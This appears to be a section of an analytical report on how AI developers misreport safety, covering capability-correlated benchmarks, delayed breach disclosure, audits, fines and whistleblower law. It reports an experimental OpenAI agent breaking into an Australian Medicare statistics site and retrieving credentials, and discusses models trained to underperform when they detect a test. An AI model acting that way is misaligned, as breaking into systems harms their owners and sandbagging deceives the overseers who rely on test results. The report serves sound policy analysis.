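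ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings. In the results below, a higher score always means a safer model.

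| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people are likely to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
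| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

In the same study, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68 per cent, so the first three tests in the table resemble capability tests at least as much as typical capability tests resemble one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The negative numbers in the table mean that more capable models did worse. A developer could truthfully report better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA for a model that flattered its users more and knew more about weapons.

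Their analysis of calibration shows how the confusion arises. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as it expects to be. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and what happened, so lower is better. In a simplified version with right and wrong answers, it is the sum of two parts:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

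The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 95 per cent confident and right 85 per cent of the time is overconfident, but gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.1275, or about 0.14. A developer that compared them by Brier score would report that the overconfident model was better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for a measure based only on the first part.

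A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. The developer's mistake is to credit its safety work without showing that the model did better than its capability alone would predict. If past models gained 6 points on a safety benchmark for every 10 points of capability, and a new model gains 10 points of capability and 7 of safety, only 1 of those 7 points needs another explanation.

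The borderline results are imprecise. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 per cent as low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent could reflect a true one anywhere from about zero to almost 70 per cent. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current models.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how safety scores change with the software around a model. When that software split a task into pieces and combined the answers, TruthfulQA scores fell by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model. The study concludes that a single combined safety score is no basis for deciding on a release. But if TruthfulQA mainly measures capability, as Ren and colleagues found, some models may just have answered less accurately when they saw only part of the task. The drop would still matter to users, but calling it a loss of good behaviour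 would be misleading.

Ren and colleagues allow that safetywashing can be accidental. They suggest that some companies report such benchmarks to appear responsible, but present no internal evidence of that motive. Google DeepMind used part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included that part as an ordinary comprehension test. Its correlation with capability was 77 per cent. Since the creators had made its purpose clear, this looks more like carelessness than honest uncertainty, but an intention to mislead would be much harder to establish.

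### The Medicare portal

A developer can also mislead by reporting a true result late. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

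OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed old test runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September.

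Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the total delay at 84 days. For roughly the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. Only the last 29 days can count as withholding, and the agency could have closed the security hole during that time if it had known about it. The agency took the site offline on 15 September.

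ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation doesn't fit well with the company's email, which still understated the breach after four weeks of checking. In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

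OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, but this case wasn't among them. The accompanying framework puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is a good argument for not announcing a security hole until its owner has fixed it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner.

The government was slow as well. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. So the agency, like OpenAI, had a reason to keep the matter quiet.

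At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information. It did so the next time, telling the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

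The evidence suggests carelessness more than a plan to hide the breach. Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed the agent, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet for much longer. Still, someone at the company knew for about four weeks and chose not to tell the agency, even if only out of caution.

Customers could see that Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing and could discount Google's assurances, whereas Services Australia had no reason to suspect that a report was due. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, say that Google released the model without a safety report, in apparent violation of promises it had made to governments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 British lawmakers later signed an open letter of protest. When Google did publish its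 results, it concluded that the model had not reached any of its dangerous-capability thresholds. Unless those results were wrong, Google had little to hide. It seems to have launched the model before finishing the report, presumably on purpose but not necessarily to deceive anyone.

### Reports against the developer's interest

Developers also publish assessments that make their models look more dangerous. Anthropic said Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and treated it as needing stronger safeguards than Sonnet 4. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI rated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" risk for hacking.

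A developer can give its model a precautionary rating even if it thinks the model is probably harmless. Suppose that safeguards cost $2 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of danger is above 2/50, or 4 per cent, so a developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent should apply them. Its rating is honest if it says that it can't rule out the danger. Readers who take "High" as a measurement will overestimate what the model can do, and a developer that wants to advertise a powerful model may welcome that mistake.

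These ratings are still some evidence of good faith, because safeguards cost money and can annoy customers. They are better evidence when the developer explains why it was unsure, because otherwise readers can't tell why one model got the benefit of the doubt and another didn't, as with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

OpenAI also published its six cases voluntarily, and a company determined to look safe would probably have withheld them. But when a developer compiles the list, readers can't tell what it left out. Similarly, Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how thorough the search was.

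Anthropic disclosed a weakness in its own evidence when it published an index of how much of its AI research is automated. It put the share of work that its Claude models "lead" at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, and stated that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Those models might unintentionally rate Claude's work too generously or misjudge who directed it.

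If the ratings overstated the true share by the same number of points each time, the February figure limits that error to at most 1 point in both February and August. A proportional error could be much larger. If the ratings always doubled the true share, it would have risen from under 0.5 per cent to 13 per cent. The ratings may also have become more generous between the two dates, for instance if a newer model made them. Anthropic could test for this by having staff rate a random sample of the same work from both months, without seeing the models' ratings, and publishing how often the staff and the models agreed.

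## Audits, penalties and legal duties to report truthfully

In the model of reports, a developer stops misreporting once the expected fine for each further point of misreporting (pF) at least equals the gain from it (λβ). A regulator can therefore deter misreporting by raising either the chance of catching a false report (p) or the fine for making one (F). Researchers have mostly studied how to improve detection, and legislators have mostly set fines.

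### Whom to check

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a regulator that lacks the resources to check everyone. Their main example is an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in assets. The regulator announces how often it will check each kind of claim. Applicants then decide whether to lie, and those who do face a penalty only if a check exposes the lie.

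The paper's formula is easy to apply to AI developers, although the paper isn't about AI. Suppose a developer can claim one of three safety ratings, which would earn it $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, and an exposed lie costs it $60 million. Nobody lies to get the lowest rating, so the regulator never needs to check claims to it. To deter a developer that deserves the lowest rating from lying, the regulator must check at least (20 − 10)/60, or 17 per cent, of claims to the middle rating and (30 − 10)/60, or 33 per cent, of claims to the top one. If the penalty doubled, half as many checks would be enough.

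Deterrence in this model is all or nothing. In one of the paper's examples, everyone with a reason to lie does so if the regulator checks fewer than a quarter of the high claims, and nobody does if it checks more. A regulator that isn't sure of the threshold should therefore check a little more than it thinks necessary, because the expense of a few extra audits is small compared with the lying that would result from falling just short.

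A very small audit budget can't deter lying, however the regulator allocates it. With the numbers above, the limit is (30 − 20)/60, or one developer in six. If the regulator can't check more than that, it is a stable outcome for every developer to claim the top rating, and the regulator does best to audit only top claims. Das and colleagues also prove that, under a fairly mild condition on the penalties, the regulator gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before deciding how often to check each claim.

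Das and colleagues assume a very large number of applicants and audits that always expose a lie. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, so a regulator could audit them all, but its audits might miss many lies. If audits exposed only half of all lies, the required audit rates would double to 33 and 67 per cent. If they exposed fewer than a third, even auditing every developer wouldn't deter false claims to the top rating.

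### Clear rules and how firms game them

When a capability threshold is precise, developers know exactly what they have to stay below. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated 80 firms that learn by trial and error how closely to approach a legal limit on risk. The firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it, and they copy profitable competitors. The simulation ran 30 times under each of the five regimes below.

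| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Firms that appear to be just inside it | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 36.7% | 28.1% | 0.175 |
| Precise, fixed rules | 41.1% | 40.3% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules, updated when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 39.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rules, set by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 37.5% | 0.183 |
| Precise, updated rules with randomised audits and outcome checks | 38.0% | 37.3% | 0.177 |

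Precise rules led firms to move closer to the limit. They also made the clustering easier to see, so the measured share rose by 12 points while the true share rose by only 4. A regulator that saw more test scores just below a threshold after clarifying its rules could easily overestimate how much developers had changed their behaviour.

The last regime used the same expected number of audits as the ordinary updated rules but made their timing less predictable. It also added outcome checks, which triggered intervention when a noisy, partly delayed signal indicated that a firm was causing harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing the outcome checks raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomisation raised it only to 0.179. With a third more audits but neither measure, harm was 0.196. This suggests that AI regulators should monitor what a model does after release as well as auditing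 pre-release tests.

The simulation is weak evidence for any particular policy, because Xufeng He chose the costs and harms instead of estimating them from real firms. Vague rules produced about as little harm as the best design, but partly because the simulation is built so that loopholes do more damage when rules are precise. The simulated firms also decide only how to behave, not what to report.

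### Paying auditors to look hard

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe firm they catch fails because firms adapt to their auditor. In their model of an AI race, governments license private regulators to audit firms. A careful auditor catches an unsafe firm 60 per cent of the time and a careless one never does, but careful auditing costs 1 unit more. Firms can see which kind of auditor they have, and in the cases that matter most they behave safely only under a careful one.

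Suppose the bounty for catching an unsafe firm is 1.2. When all firms are safe, a careful auditor earns no bounty and loses 1, while a careless one breaks even. Auditors therefore learn to be careless, and firms go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues would instead pay every auditor 1.2 in advance and take the money back from any that missed a violation. A careful auditor then keeps the payment and makes 0.2, while a careless one loses it when the violations come to light and makes nothing. The payment only has to be slightly larger than the extra cost of being careful.

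This scheme is hard to start where firms are unsafe regardless of who audits them. A careful auditor must then catch both of two competing firms to keep its payment, which happens only 36 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.57 on average. The government also needs its own way to discover what the auditors missed. The Gujarat pollution experiment used repeat measurements for this. In AI, a second team could repeat a sample of tests, although a missed capability might not show up until someone used it.

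### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to pass a test. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, and turned the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving it turned them down, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

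The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers from West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. It expected American cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In the results, published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit.

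The gap found in road tests didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, only after regulators put its sales at risk by refusing to approve the next year's diesels without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

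An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving evaluators a different model from the one its customers use, or by training a model to underperform when it recognises a test. Comparing test results with everyday use would help to expose a model that behaves well only during tests. It would be less useful for finding a hidden skill. A car pollutes whenever someone drives it, but a model that can design a pathogen may never show this unless someone asks it to.

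### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one well-behaved public model could miss a riskier internal one. They describe four levels of audit:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | Can detect | Can't detect |
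|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal | Intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, sample logs, staff interviews, the model without safeguards | Cherry-picked results, broken safety policies | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
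| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related messages | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet level 1 and that the most advanced reach level 2 soon. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. The levels that developers could adopt now are therefore better at finding mistakes than lies. Level 2 would still catch some important kinds of misreporting. Its auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. The second check is meant to catch developers that submit a different model for testing,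 much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less during emissions tests.

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing large companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of annual revenue from a developer with sales of $500 million. Time and qualified people are harder to spare than money when developers are racing each other. Some evaluators said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days instead of weeks to test new models. They often had to share a single, limited connection to the model with other testers.

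Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because auditors would see trade secrets and information that could help attackers. Companies already deal with similar risks when they let a possible buyer inspect their records, for instance by allowing outsiders to read files only on monitored computers. Software that lets auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

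The hardest objection to AI audits is that the auditors may not be independent. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a former METR researcher told Axios that they have to stay on the companies' "good side". Financial auditors often limit how much of their income can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent, but so few companies build frontier models that AI auditors might struggle to do the same. Many experts also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. They also want auditors' pay not to depend on that company, but haven't settled on a way to do this. Some of them work for organisations that could carry out the audits, so they have an interest in the proposal.

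Auditors also need a way to respond when a developer refuses to show them something. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst unless the developer has a good reason for refusing. Withholding information would then count against the developer, because the auditor, unlike an ordinary reader, knows exactly what it asked for.

### What the law forbids

In December 2026 several laws penalise false statements by AI developers, but they protect different audiences.

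| Law | Applies to | Statements | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers; fines only for those with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it; for large developers, also compliance with their own safety frameworks | $1 million per violation | A public allegation against OpenAI; no known fine |
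| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Information the European Commission requests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |
| US securities law | Anyone raising money from investors | Anything material to investors | Fines, damages, prison for fraud | Cases against smaller firms |
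| US consumer law | Businesses selling to the public | Deceptive claims about products | Mostly orders and refunds | Cases against smaller firms |

The two state laws use nearly the same words. The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The ban therefore doesn't cover an inflated maths score, but it probably covers a false claim that a model can't help make a bioweapon. The wording doesn't distinguish between understating and overstating a catastrophic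 risk, so it could also apply to a developer that exaggerates one.

Both laws exempt reasonable statements that a developer made in good faith. This protects honest errors, but it means a prosecutor needs evidence of what the developer knew. New York makes this evidence slightly easier to get by requiring developers to keep, for five years, anything they redact from their published reports. It also requires them to explain each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret.

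The first public dispute under California's ban was about the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the framework required for a model with a "High" hacking risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous. A developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework, because violations are then harder to prove.

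A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption reduces that danger, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. But the objection probably holds for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary.

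The duty to report incidents is narrow. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but most parts of the definition require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare site would probably not have qualified, unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028, while California and New York do not require them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois could have the same problem as Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to please their clients.

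Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the AI Act if they intentionally or negligently give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is easier to prove than deceit, so the EU rule is stricter than the American state laws in this respect. However, it applies only to providers' answers to the Commission, so it doesn't cover a misleading table of results published at a model's launch.

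American regulators and prosecutors have used older laws against false claims about AI's abilities. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed its customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that people did almost all the work. The Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which advertised an AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate when independent tests found it was 53 per cent accurate. All these claims were specific enough to check, and none of the companies developed frontier models.

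In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and carries no penalty, but a company that falsely claimed in public to follow it might face a case under consumer or securities law.

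### Fines and what a lie is worth

California and New York originally considered much larger fines. California cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

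California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that can face these fines, takes in that much in roughly 18 hours, and one with revenue of $50 billion does so in less than 11 minutes. Suppose a false safety claim lets the larger developer launch a model a week early, and the launch raises its revenue by a tenth. The extra week would bring in about $96 million. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the gain would be nearly ten times the maximum fine, so the fine wouldn't deter the developer from lying even if it was certain to be caught.

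Prosecutors might treat each false statement as a separate violation. It would take 33 violations for New York's penalties to match the full $96 million. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer is $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed $96 million if the chance of paying it were above 6.4 per cent.

The cap also makes the fine less effective at deterring large lies. In the model, F is a fine per point, so a bigger lie costs more. Under the state laws, the fine rises with the severity of the violation, but a bigger lie doesn't increase it once it reaches the maximum. In the earlier example, a developer gained a net 16 by overstating by 4 points. It would still overstate by 4 points if the expected fine were a flat 15, but wouldn't overstate at all if it were 17.

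A developer risks more than state fines, particularly once it sells shares to the public. Under American securities law, a company is liable for material false statements in the document it files for the sale, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. If it sold $10 billion of shares and a false statement later cost the buyers a tenth of their money, it could owe them $1 billion. That is a much stronger reason for honesty than SB 53 provides, but only if the lie affects the share price, and a false claim about pathogens might not do so until after a disaster.

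### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can reveal a lie that an auditor would miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended protecting both whistleblowers and outside evaluators who act in good faith, but SB 53 protects only the whistleblowers.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the protection, although developers often use contractors to test models.

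The earlier example of leaks, where 20 people knew about a lie and the chance of a leak was 33 per cent, gives a rough idea of how much difference narrow coverage makes. If protection raised each person's chance of speaking up from 2 to 5 per cent, the chance of a leak would be 64 per cent. If only 3 of the 20 were protected, the chance would be 39 per cent. The people who know about a false safety result may mostly be safety staff, whom the narrow rule covers, and the difference would then be smaller.

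The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general employment law protects workers, including contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a serious danger to the public. Under federal securities law, the SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. The law also bans agreements that stop employees from going to the SEC. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's contracts did this. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure agreements.
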